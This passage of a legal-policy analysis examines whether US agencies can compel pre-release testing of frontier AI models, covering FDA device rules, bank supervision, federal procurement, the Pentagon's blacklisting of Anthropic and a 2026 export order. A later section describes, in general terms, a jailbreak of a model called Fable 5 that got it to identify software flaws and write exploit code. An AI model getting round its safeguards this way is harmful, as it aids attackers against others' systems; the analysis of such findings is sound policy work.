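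This is more testing than federal law now requires of any AI developer for a general-purpose model, but it doesn't include the network trial. Since 2023, makers of internet-connected devices have had to submit plans for dealing with security flaws (21 U.S.C. 360n-2). That requirement protects the device against hackers but doesn't make the company find out whether the device could hack other systems.

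### A general model advertised for medical use

Suppose the refusing developer releases its model for general use and advertises on its website that the model can read your blood tests and tell you which medicine to take. The advertisement is evidence of intended use, so the FDA could treat this function as a device and object to its being sold without review.

Under 21 U.S.C. 360j(o)(2), the FDA may not regulate a software function that isn't a medical device just because it is in the same product as one that is, but it may consider how that function affects the medical one. So the agency could ask whether teaching the model to write code had made its advice on blood tests worse, but not whether the model can write code that breaks into a power company's network.

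The developer can also withdraw its medical claim. The FDA often begins with a warning letter that gives a company 15 working days to respond. The company could delete the advertisement within that time and release the model soon afterward. The FDA might reply that the design still shows a medical purpose, particularly if the company had built and kept a screen for uploading blood tests. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* notes that functionality can bring software under FDA oversight just as claims can. That argument would justify action against the screen, but the company could remove that too.

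Milder advertising would help the company more than a disclaimer. In the discussion paper, the FDA noted that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make an answer less directive if it otherwise tells the patient what to do. But the FDA has a policy of leaving low-risk wellness products alone, and ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* advises companies seeking to use it to keep their claims, design and marketing strictly about wellness. Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative AI feature in 2024 that turns users' data into personal wellness recommendations, and said it didn't have to submit the feature for review. An AI developer could likewise advertise tips on sleep and exercise.

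### A general model that users ask about symptoms

The case closest to the refusing developer's plans is a general-use model whose maker doesn't mention medicine. Users will still ask it about their symptoms, and the company knows this. At an FDA advisory meeting in November 2025, an AI ethics researcher cited a study in which nearly a quarter of people who used large language models said they had used one for mental health.

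The FDA would have to argue that the developer intends a use that it can foresee. The regulation on intended use gives the agency some support, because it counts a product's design as evidence of intent. A developer may have deliberately paid doctors to grade its model's answers or published the model's scores on a medical benchmark. The developer could answer that it also hired lawyers and chemists, and that it was making the model less likely to hurt people who would ask about their health whether or not it wanted them to.

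The developer would probably win under current law. In *Action on Smoking and Health v. Harris* (1980), campaigners wanted the FDA to regulate cigarettes, arguing that people smoked them for nicotine's effects on the body. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the agency's refusal. It reasoned that when a seller makes no medical claims, consumers' behavior can establish that the seller intended a medical use only if they use the product almost exclusively for that purpose. People use general-purpose models for homework, letters, software and much else, so health questions would fall far short of that standard.

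The FDA hasn't tried to make the argument either. The committee's chair, Ami Bhatt, opened the November 2025 meeting on generative AI for mental health by excluding broadly available AI tools from the discussion (FDA, 2025). The committee discussed products that companies intend for treating mental illness, such as a prescription therapy program for a patient with depression. MedTech Dive describes commercial chatbots as outside the FDA's purview and quotes a patients' advocate who wants oversight of them whether or not anyone markets them for health.

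The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper leaves this open too. The FDA recognized that a conversation can begin with general information and become more directive with each answer, but Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper doesn't explain which functions count as devices. If the FDA decided that a general chatbot's answers about symptoms were a device function, it could require clinical tests of those answers. The rule on products with several functions would still prevent the agency from requiring tests of the model's hacking ability.

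### The model underneath a medical device

Many medical products run on a model that another company made. A government lawyer could try to use one of these products to compel testing of a model whose developer has refused it, because Congress defined a device to include "any component, part, or accessory". If a hospital supplier builds a diagnostic chatbot on that developer's model, the model looks like a component.

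However, the component must also have a medical purpose, and the FDA's own position further weakens the argument. In *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a summary written for an advisory meeting, the FDA said that foundation models, its term for general-purpose models, are generally not intended for use as devices. It also said that a device may send questions to a model that isn't itself a device. The argument would be stronger if the developer had made a special version of its model for the hospital supplier, but then the FDA would be reviewing that version rather than the general-purpose model.

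The hospital supplier therefore has to test the finished product, which can be difficult when the developer keeps the model's training and updates secret. The FDA has suggested that model developers could send the agency a confidential file on how a model works, what data it was trained on and how it fails. A device maker could then refer to the file in its own application without seeing it. Drug regulators already use a similar arrangement for suppliers such as the makers of gel capsules. Sending a file would be voluntary and would not clear the model for any medical use.

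If the developer refused to send a file, the FDA could tell the hospital supplier that its application lacked necessary evidence. The supplier might then offer the developer more money for the information or switch to another model. Either response would put commercial pressure on the developer, but refusing would break no law, and the developer could still release its general model on the planned day.

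Formal FDA policy on generative AI is probably not close. Comments on the paper closed on 19 October, and Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the agency had received hundreds. The head of its digital health center has said the goal is formal guidance, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Covington's lawyers thought guidance could take months or years, noting that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance only years later. The FDA also declined to say whether its existing powers cover the ideas in the paper. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt its authority over software that does a doctor's job. If the agency is unsure of its authority over AI that diagnoses patients, it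 is unlikely to claim authority over other AI.

### Banks and the models they use

Bank supervisors regulate companies instead of products, so they don't need to show that a model counts as a "device" or similar product. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) do most of this work at the federal level. Their examiners can inspect nearly everything a bank does. If they find an unsafe or unsound practice, their agency can use 12 U.S.C. 1818 to order the bank to stop it and correct the problem.

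Banks have long used mathematical models, for example to estimate how likely a borrower is to default, and a bad model can lose a bank a great deal of money. In 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued guidance, SR 11-7, which asked banks to have their models validated by people who had not built them. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced its replacement on 17 April 2026. The new version also discusses how to validate vendor products, according to regreport.info's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026). The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says the new guidance is expected to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

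The 2026 guidance excludes generative and agentic AI models. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* quotes the OCC's explanation that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving." *OCC, Fed, and FDIC Just Replaced SR 11-7* (Leung, 2026) adds that the guidance is, by its own terms, not enforceable and that the agencies plan to ask for public input on AI separately. For frontier models, examiners therefore have to rely on their general power over unsafe practices.

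That power can still lead to a test. Suppose a large bank uses the refusing developer's model to answer customers' questions about their loans, and an examiner learns that nobody at the bank has checked whether a customer could trick the model into revealing another person's account information. The agency could treat this as an unsafe practice and require the bank to run the test or stop using the model. The bank would probably ask the developer for help. If the developer refused, the bank could test the version it had bought or cancel the contract.

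Supervisors have a more direct route under the Bank Service Company Act (12 U.S.C. 1867), which lets them examine certain services that an outside company performs for a bank as if the bank were performing them itself. An AI developer might dispute whether supplying a model is one of those services, which Congress described with tasks like bookkeeping and preparing statements in mind. Even if the developer lost, supervisors could examine only the work it did for a bank that had hired it. The developer could avoid examination by having no bank customers, or delay it by releasing its model to everyone else first.

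### Risks that come before any use

Each of these regulators has authority over a particular use of a model. The FDA can demand tests of a model's medical answers, and the FAA can demand tests of its performance in a cockpit, once someone has chosen it for that use. But a model acquires the ability to attack a network or help make a pathogen during training, before its developer has decided whom to sell it to. The model keeps that ability in a hospital, a car or a toy, and a regulator testing it for one of those uses has no reason to check for the ability and often no authority to do so.

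Even together, these regulators leave gaps. A developer that sold its model to hospitals, airlines and banks could face three reviews, and it's possible that none would include the network trial. For some uses, no agency approves the software before sale. Congress hasn't told any agency to approve security software, even when a developer clearly advertises it to security teams as a tool for breaking into their own systems. The FDA doesn't approve software for designing new drugs either. It reviews the drugs, which companies must test on people whatever software designed them.

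Bullock and colleagues surveyed the government's options in 2024 and deliberately erred on the side of inclusion. Their list includes copyright law and the Atomic Energy Act but omits device approval, aircraft certification, chemical testing, product safety, vehicle recalls and bank supervision. Product regulators would have been of little use for the general licensing system they had in mind.

How a model is used does affect these risks. If only radiologists can reach a model, and only through a hospital's own system, it will give an attacker little help, however capable it is at hacking. Product law is reasonably well suited to such a model. But the refusing developer plans to offer its model to anyone with an internet connection, for any purpose, and doesn't need approval from any of these agencies to do so.

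## Testing as a condition of government contracts

The federal government also buys AI models, and as a customer it can require testing as a condition of sale without relying on any regulator's statute. But a developer can turn down the sale and release the model anyway, so such a condition does not compel testing before release.

A testing condition binds a company once it signs the contract, and could even cover the model it releases to the public. Suppose the Energy Department agreed to buy a developer's models for three years, provided that its staff could test each new one 30 days before public release. If the developer released a model without that test, the department could cancel the contract and claim damages, though it would struggle to show how much money the missed test had cost it. The government's main purchasing rules don't require agencies to include a term like this.

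### What the purchasing rules require

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal spending and management, sets most of the rules for civilian agencies. In April 2025 it issued two memoranda, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, covers the military and intelligence agencies. All three memoranda bind agencies, and they affect a company only through the contracts it signs.

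| Instrument | What gets tested | When |
|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | AI that an agency will use for high-impact decisions | Before the agency uses it |
| M-25-22 | The system a company offers or sells to an agency | Before the award where practicable, then regularly |
| FedRAMP, a security program for cloud services | The cloud service that runs the model | Before agencies put their data on it |
| Defense Department evaluations | Each new model offered for the department's systems | Before operational use |
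| NSPM-11 | Systems that national security agencies adopt | No date relative to release |

None of these deadlines depends on when the public gets the model. M-25-21 lists "pre-deployment testing" among its safeguards for high-impact AI, as Federal Budget IQ's *White House Shifts AI Policy Direction* notes. High-impact AI is AI whose output is the main basis for decisions that seriously affect matters such as people's rights, benefits or safety. But "deployment" there means the agency's own use, so an agency could comply by testing a model that had been on sale for a year.

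*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22; Vought, 2025) has the most detailed terms. Agencies must, "to the greatest extent practicable, test proposed solutions" when they compare offers. Contracts must let the agency keep evaluating the system afterward, perhaps every three or six months. Vendors must "provide the access and time necessary for agencies to complete independent evaluation", and they shouldn't be able to see the agency's test data. An agency may let the vendor run the tests, but it must ask for results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, if practicable.

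Suppose a developer releases a model in June, and in July the Department of Veterans Affairs invites offers for a model to help decide disability claims. In September, the department's staff test the developer's model on old claims and learn how often it misreads a medical record. They have no reason to check whether it can break into a power company's network, because Vought said the purpose of independent evaluation is to make sure a system is fit for the agency's use.

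M-25-22 also has large exceptions. It doesn't apply to intelligence agencies, to AI components of national security systems, or to AI that a contractor chooses to use while doing other work. It also exempts common commercial products with AI built in, such as a word processor that suggests text. Agencies had to follow it for contracts they advertised from the end of September 2025, so older contracts may lack these terms until agencies renew them.

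More recent procurement policies deal mainly with subjects other than testing. In December 2025 OMB issued M-26-04, which requires agencies' contracts for large language models to include terms on truthful and ideologically neutral answers. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government, proposed a standard clause for AI sold through its catalog that would require vendors to license their systems for any lawful government purpose. GSA also runs FedRAMP, which checks how well a cloud service protects government data, so a service can pass at the highest level even if its model is very good at attacking other networks.

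In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump told national security agencies to carry out "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" of their AI systems. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had until 3 October to submit standard methods for this. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expected such policies to become contract requirements.

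But NSPM-11 is mostly about getting models to soldiers and analysts faster. It orders agencies to speed up purchasing to close the gap between what the public and national security staff can use, which implies that the public often gets a model first. It also provides for joint exercises in which the government and companies attack AI systems to find their weaknesses, but only with "willing" companies.

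### The version the government buys

A test for a government customer may involve a different model from the one the public uses. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Defense Department, describes one example, a set of models called Claude Gov that Anthropic made for national security customers. The department has used Claude Gov since March 2025. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov's monitoring only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see, and it can't change the model's behavior.

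The usage terms differ too. By January 2026 the Pentagon's terms permitted offensive cyber operations, which Anthropic restricts for ordinary customers. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version in 2025, and it refused some of the agency's prompts.

Evaluators can learn more about a model's dangerous abilities from a government version than from the public one, as they can from the reduced-safeguard models that developers lend to CAISI, but they learn little about whether the public version's safeguards work. To learn both, an agency would have to ask for both versions in the contract, and a company could reasonably question why the agency needs to test a version it isn't buying.

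### How much a contract is worth

Federal contracts bring a leading developer little money compared with its other sales. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, an average of at most $100 million a year. Google, OpenAI and xAI received agreements with the same ceiling that summer. In February 2026, during its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic said its revenue was running at about $14 billion a year. The agreement's average annual value was less than 1% of that, and Anthropic's revenue has since grown several-fold. When Anthropic agreed with GSA in August 2025 to supply Claude to all three branches of government, it charged a nominal $1.

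A smaller company would feel more pressure. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue might accept almost any test if $100 million of that came from the Pentagon. A federal contract also reassures other customers, particularly banks and defense suppliers, and its loss can frighten them. Anthropic gave the federal appeals court in Washington evidence that the Pentagon's actions could cost it contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Much of the damage would come from customers who no longer wanted to be associated with Anthropic.

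The government needs the developers too. Only a few companies make frontier models, and in NSPM-11 Trump ordered agencies to make the most advanced ones broadly available "without delay". An agency that insisted on a long test before buying would delay its own staff's access. While the Pentagon was removing Claude in April 2026, the NSA and NASA were reportedly starting to use Anthropic's newer model, Mythos. A developer with the best model for finding software flaws has a good chance of negotiating a weaker testing clause.

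Section 3(b) of NSPM-11 requires agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies, including contracts where the company is only a subcontractor. Testing is one of those policies, so a supplier that kept refusing tests of the systems it sold could lose its national security work. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year, for instance to keep testing the company's models.

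### The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, has already used its purchasing power to punish a developer, Anthropic, in a dispute over limits on military use of Claude, not over testing. In the fall of 2025, the department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The department and its cloud providers were already testing each new Claude model before operational use, and Anthropic neither ran nor supervised those tests. Anthropic kept its voluntary testing agreement with CAISI throughout the dispute.

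On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, and said that otherwise he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with it. Read literally, that would have stopped Amazon and Google, which both sell to the Pentagon, from renting Anthropic the computers it runs on.

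The department then issued two formal designations, under different statutes:

- **10 U.S.C. 3252** lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from certain national security systems. It covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert them.
- **41 U.S.C. 4713**, from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, lets agency heads exclude a supplier because of the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. A company has 60 days to challenge an exclusion in the federal appeals court in Washington, as Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*, explained.

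Anthropic sued over both on 9 March, and the two courts reached opposite results.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the section 3252 designation in March and ruled it unlawful on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum. Two days after the date on the memorandum, its author, Under Secretary Emil Michael, emailed Anthropic's chief executive about a new contract and said "I think we are very close here."

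Judge Lin also ruled that Hegseth had no authority to make defense contractors cut all ties with Anthropic. The government's lawyers had already retreated from that position. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, they accepted that contractors could use Claude for other customers and even that, under this designation, a contractor could use Claude with a general license to write software for a military system.

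The appeals court in Washington upheld the section 4713 designation by 2–1 on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and allowed by its contract. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported. The majority read "otherwise manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. That reading is very broad, since every software company arranges and controls the design of its product.

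Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, the statute doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Her reading fits better with the words around "otherwise manipulate". Those words describe sabotage and malicious functions, whereas a supplier that states its restrictions in the contract isn't hiding anything from the buyer.

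The appeals court's ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, but it doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the administration urged the court to refuse on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The full court does not appear to have decided by early December, so the section 4713 designation still stands.

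### Blacklisting a company that refuses tests

Neither court considered whether the Pentagon may blacklist a company for refusing tests. Under the appeals court's reading of section 4713, the department would have a fairly good argument for doing so. If its staff can't examine a model, they can't tell whether the developer has built in limits that would make it fail during an operation. That is a more direct concern about the product than the one the department raised against Anthropic, whose models it could test without limit.

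Still, the department could only exclude the company from defense work. The refusing developer sells nothing to the government, so the designation would bring it bad publicity and perhaps make some customers nervous, but would neither require testing nor delay the release. If the developer had campaigned publicly against mandatory testing, it could use Judge Lin's ruling to argue that the Pentagon was punishing it for its opinions.

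Hegseth's original announcement would have been a much greater threat. A developer that lost its cloud provider might be unable to release the model at all, and would probably agree within days to be tested. Judge Lin's ruling against the wider ban therefore matters more to the refusing developer than either formal designation.

### When a buyer's conditions amount to regulation

Critics of government purchasing power argue that a large enough buyer can regulate an industry through its contracts. Companies that can't afford to lose the government's business must obey its conditions as they would a law, even though Congress hasn't voted on them. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the appeals court had given the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The administration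 replied that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance.

The same appeals court accepted a version of the critics' argument in *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996). President Clinton had barred federal agencies from contracting with employers that permanently replaced striking workers. The government said it was only choosing its suppliers, but the court treated the order as regulation, partly because federal contractors employed about a fifth of the country's workers. It struck down the order for conflicting with federal labor law, which lets employers hire permanent replacements. A developer challenging a testing condition would have a harder case, since no federal statute gives it a comparable right to release untested models.

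Nobody has a right to a government contract. The D.C. Circuit relied on this principle in *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), when it upheld President Carter's requirement that contractors follow his guidelines on wages and prices. Carter could rely on a statute about economical and efficient purchasing, and the court thought the guidelines were connected closely enough to saving the government money. Any private customer may refuse to buy an untested product, and it would be strange if the government could not.

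The case for requiring a test is convincing when an agency tests the model it is buying, but weaker when the test has less to do with the purchase. Procurement law (41 U.S.C. 3306) lets civilian agencies include restrictive conditions only as far as their needs require or another law authorizes. An agency buying a model to draft letters can test whether the model leaks personal data. It would have trouble showing that it also needs to test whether the public version could help someone make a pathogen.

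The critics' argument is also weak for frontier models at present because private customers provide nearly all of the leading developers' revenue. These companies can refuse the government's terms and survive, as Anthropic did.

A developer can avoid testing required by federal contracts by staying out of those contracts, but this would be harder if agencies also imposed conditions on its suppliers. If the government refused to buy cloud services from any company that hosted untested frontier models, the developer would have to accept testing, own its data centers, or find a provider willing to give up federal business. Most of the few companies with enough computing power to serve a frontier model to millions of people also sell to the government. The agencies would have to show why buying their own cloud services securely required control over what a supplier's other customers run.

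## Export licenses and emergency powers used to hold back a model

A developer that refuses testing can stay out of federal contracts, but offering its model abroad may bring it under export law. The Commerce Department can require a company to get a license before providing a product to foreigners. In June 2026 the department did this to Anthropic, which withdrew two models worldwide and returned them to the market after promising the government more access for testing. No export statute mentions tests of AI models. The department's power to do the same to a developer that refused to cooperate depends largely on whether letting a foreigner use a model counts as an export.

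### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. The public got Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which has fewer, went to a small group of partners who use it to defend their own systems. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), US officials, the UK's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to get around Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

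At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Effective immediately, the company needed a license to give either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. News Times (2026) reported that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary but threatened criminal and civil penalties. Under the Export Control Reform Act, a willful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

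Lutnick did not order Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. Over 80 security specialists, some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked Lutnick in an open letter to end the ban, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*.

Two weeks later, Lutnick partly eased the restrictions. His letter of 26 June let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to organizations named in an annex, and to foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He could change the list at any time, and Fable 5 stayed offline. On 30 June he withdrew the license requirement for both models. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* reports that he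 wrote on X that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

"Approve" is a surprising word for a commerce secretary to use here, because no statute gives the Commerce Department the job of approving AI models. The FDA, by contrast, approves heart valves because Congress told it to.

### The disputed jailbreak

The dispute began when researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards (a jailbreak). The jailbreak made the model identify flaws in software and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

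Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, summarized the government's side as told by David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that Anthropic refused the administration's request to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. He thought the jailbreak made Fable 5 usable as a cyber weapon and called the export control a reluctant last resort. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

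Anthropic said the method mostly consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day. On the day of the order, it said officials had given it only verbal evidence. It then tried the same tasks on other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. It said every model it tried could write the same exploit, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, no company could release a new model.

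Anthropic ran these comparisons itself and had a large financial stake in the result. Still, it named the models, so others can check the comparisons, whereas the government has published no evidence. Anthropic also said that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI does hold that view, the old safeguards seem a poor reason for a worldwide ban. But CAISI no longer publishes its assessments, so outsiders can't confirm Anthropic's account.

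The two sides may also have been asking different questions. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguished two ways to decide when a model needs controls. Anthropic's comparison nearly settles the matter if officials ask whether the model lets an attacker do more than existing tools do, but it is irrelevant if they ask only whether the model has a dangerous ability. Hoefer saw a serious argument for the second approach, because nobody can take an ability back once it has spread. He also noted that the government had published no standard linking test results to restrictions, so a developer couldn't know in advance which question officials would ask.

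Hoefer mentioned another possible motive, which was concern that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. A single-source report attributed the order partly to this concern, but Anthropic says officials never raised it. If officials had evidence of such access, it would have supported an export control much better than the jailbreak did.

Some observers instead suspected that the export order came from a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company in February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. The government's request to OpenAI two weeks later makes this explanation less convincing, though only Anthropic received an order.

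### The two provisions Lutnick cited

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control products and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The department's export bureau, BIS, does this through the Export Administration Regulations. Most controls depend on a public list of items that need a license for certain destinations. A rule issued in the last days of the Biden administration would have added the weights of some advanced models to the list, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule.

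BIS can also act without changing the list, by sending an is-informed letter to tell one company that a specified export now needs a license. The letter takes effect immediately, and BIS doesn't have to publish it or invite comments. BIS has used such letters fairly often to stop sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review export license applications. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the Anthropic letter and didn't need to.

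Until the letter became public, lawyers had to guess at its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive* pointed to the Act's power to require licenses for activities that may help develop weapons of mass destruction, which is the usual basis for letters about chips. Bloomberg published the text on 16 June. Lutnick had cited two other provisions:

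- **50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1)**, a section of the Act that lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
- **15 C.F.R. 744.22(b)**, a regulation that lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

Section 4817 helps the government because it lists is-informed letters as one kind of interim control. But the section covers technologies that agencies have first identified together, in a process that includes public comment. Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June whether he had followed that process before treating the models as an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). Kessler's testimony suggests that Lutnick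 hadn't. Kessler's description of how is-informed letters usually work doesn't explain how Commerce could skip the identification that section 4817 requires.

The regulation on military intelligence requires no such process, but it applies to particular users in particular countries. Chinese military intelligence would presumably want a model that finds unknown software flaws. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that this risk has some factual basis, but finds no precedent for using it to require a license for every foreigner in the world. Such a requirement would cover civilians in countries the regulation doesn't list, such as Canada.

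The government could reply that Anthropic couldn't tell an ordinary Canadian user from a spy using a Canadian account, so only a worldwide rule would keep the model from the spy. This argument has some force, but BIS could make it about nearly any software sold online, and the regulation's list of countries would then mean very little.

### Whether using a model is an export

Both provisions apply only when there is an export or a later transfer abroad. The Act defines "export" to include sending an item out of the United States. The definition also covers releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which lawyers call a deemed export. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who isn't a US citizen or a lawful permanent resident, so a Canadian engineer in San Francisco on a work visa counts.

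If the dentist asks Fable 5 to check the code of her appointment system, her question goes to a server, perhaps in Virginia, which sends back a few hundred words. Rozenshtein assessed whether Anthropic might have exported the model's weights, the answer or the use of the model.

Export law fits a model's weights best, because they are the technology itself. If Anthropic sent a copy to Toronto, that would look like an export. But customers who use the model remotely never receive the weights, so controlling them mainly affects the company's own foreign staff. The government would also have to show that the weights are necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, because that is how the Act defines technology. Mayer Brown pointed out that Lutnick didn't identify one.

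The model's answer does leave the country. Rozenshtein thought some answers arguably count as technology, for example if they contain information necessary to make the cyberattack tools that BIS controls. That would be a good reason to require a license for exploit code, but a much weaker one for stopping the model from checking a dentist's appointment system. Lutnick also restricted the models as a whole, not particular kinds of answers. To defend that, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which the two sides dispute.

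Lutnick therefore needed the third possibility, that letting a foreigner use the model is itself an export, but BIS's past statements weigh against that reading. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June 2026, BIS said that using software remotely isn't an export if no technology or source code changes hands. In 2016 it added that potential access to technology isn't a release of it, a point that Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* discusses at length. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access. The vote suggests that many members thought BIS lacked this power, though one chamber's vote in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018.

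The government's best response is to point to distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek extract its models' abilities this way. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model, selling them starts to look like a slow way of exporting it. Harvard Law Review countered with a comparison to ordinary software. With a lot of effort, an engineer can work backward from object code, the version a computer runs, to something like the source code that programmers write, yet BIS doesn't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The comparison is good for now, but it will weaken if distillation becomes much easier.

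A company has two further defenses. The regulations don't cover widely published software, and Congress barred controls under section 4817 on anything exempt under the main emergency sanctions law, including "informational materials" such as books and films. A chatbot's answers might qualify as informational materials, though no court has ruled that they do.

Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" the day before Bloomberg published the letter. His judgment still seems right for a narrow order about weights or exploit code. But Lutnick's order was far broader, and Rozenshtein doubted that remote use counts as an export.

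### Safety as a reason for export control

Critics also objected that Commerce was using export law to fix an unsafe product. Bloomberg Law wrote in *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) that Lutnick had stretched technology-transfer laws to cover mere use of a model.

Lutnick's letter restricted access to Fable 5 by nationality but left Anthropic free to serve Americans, who could exploit a jailbreak as easily as foreigners could. If the concern was a defect in the model, this was an odd way to address it. The government has a partial answer, because the Act's purposes include preventing attacks on critical infrastructure. Officials may therefore consider a model's hacking ability when assessing threats from abroad. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick described the problem as "diversion risks", the usual term for goods reaching the wrong foreign buyer. That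 wording kept the order within the language of export law, even though the dispute ended with a better filter for all users.

That filter blocks the method from Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, according to Anthropic. It also interrupts harmless coding work more often than the old one did.

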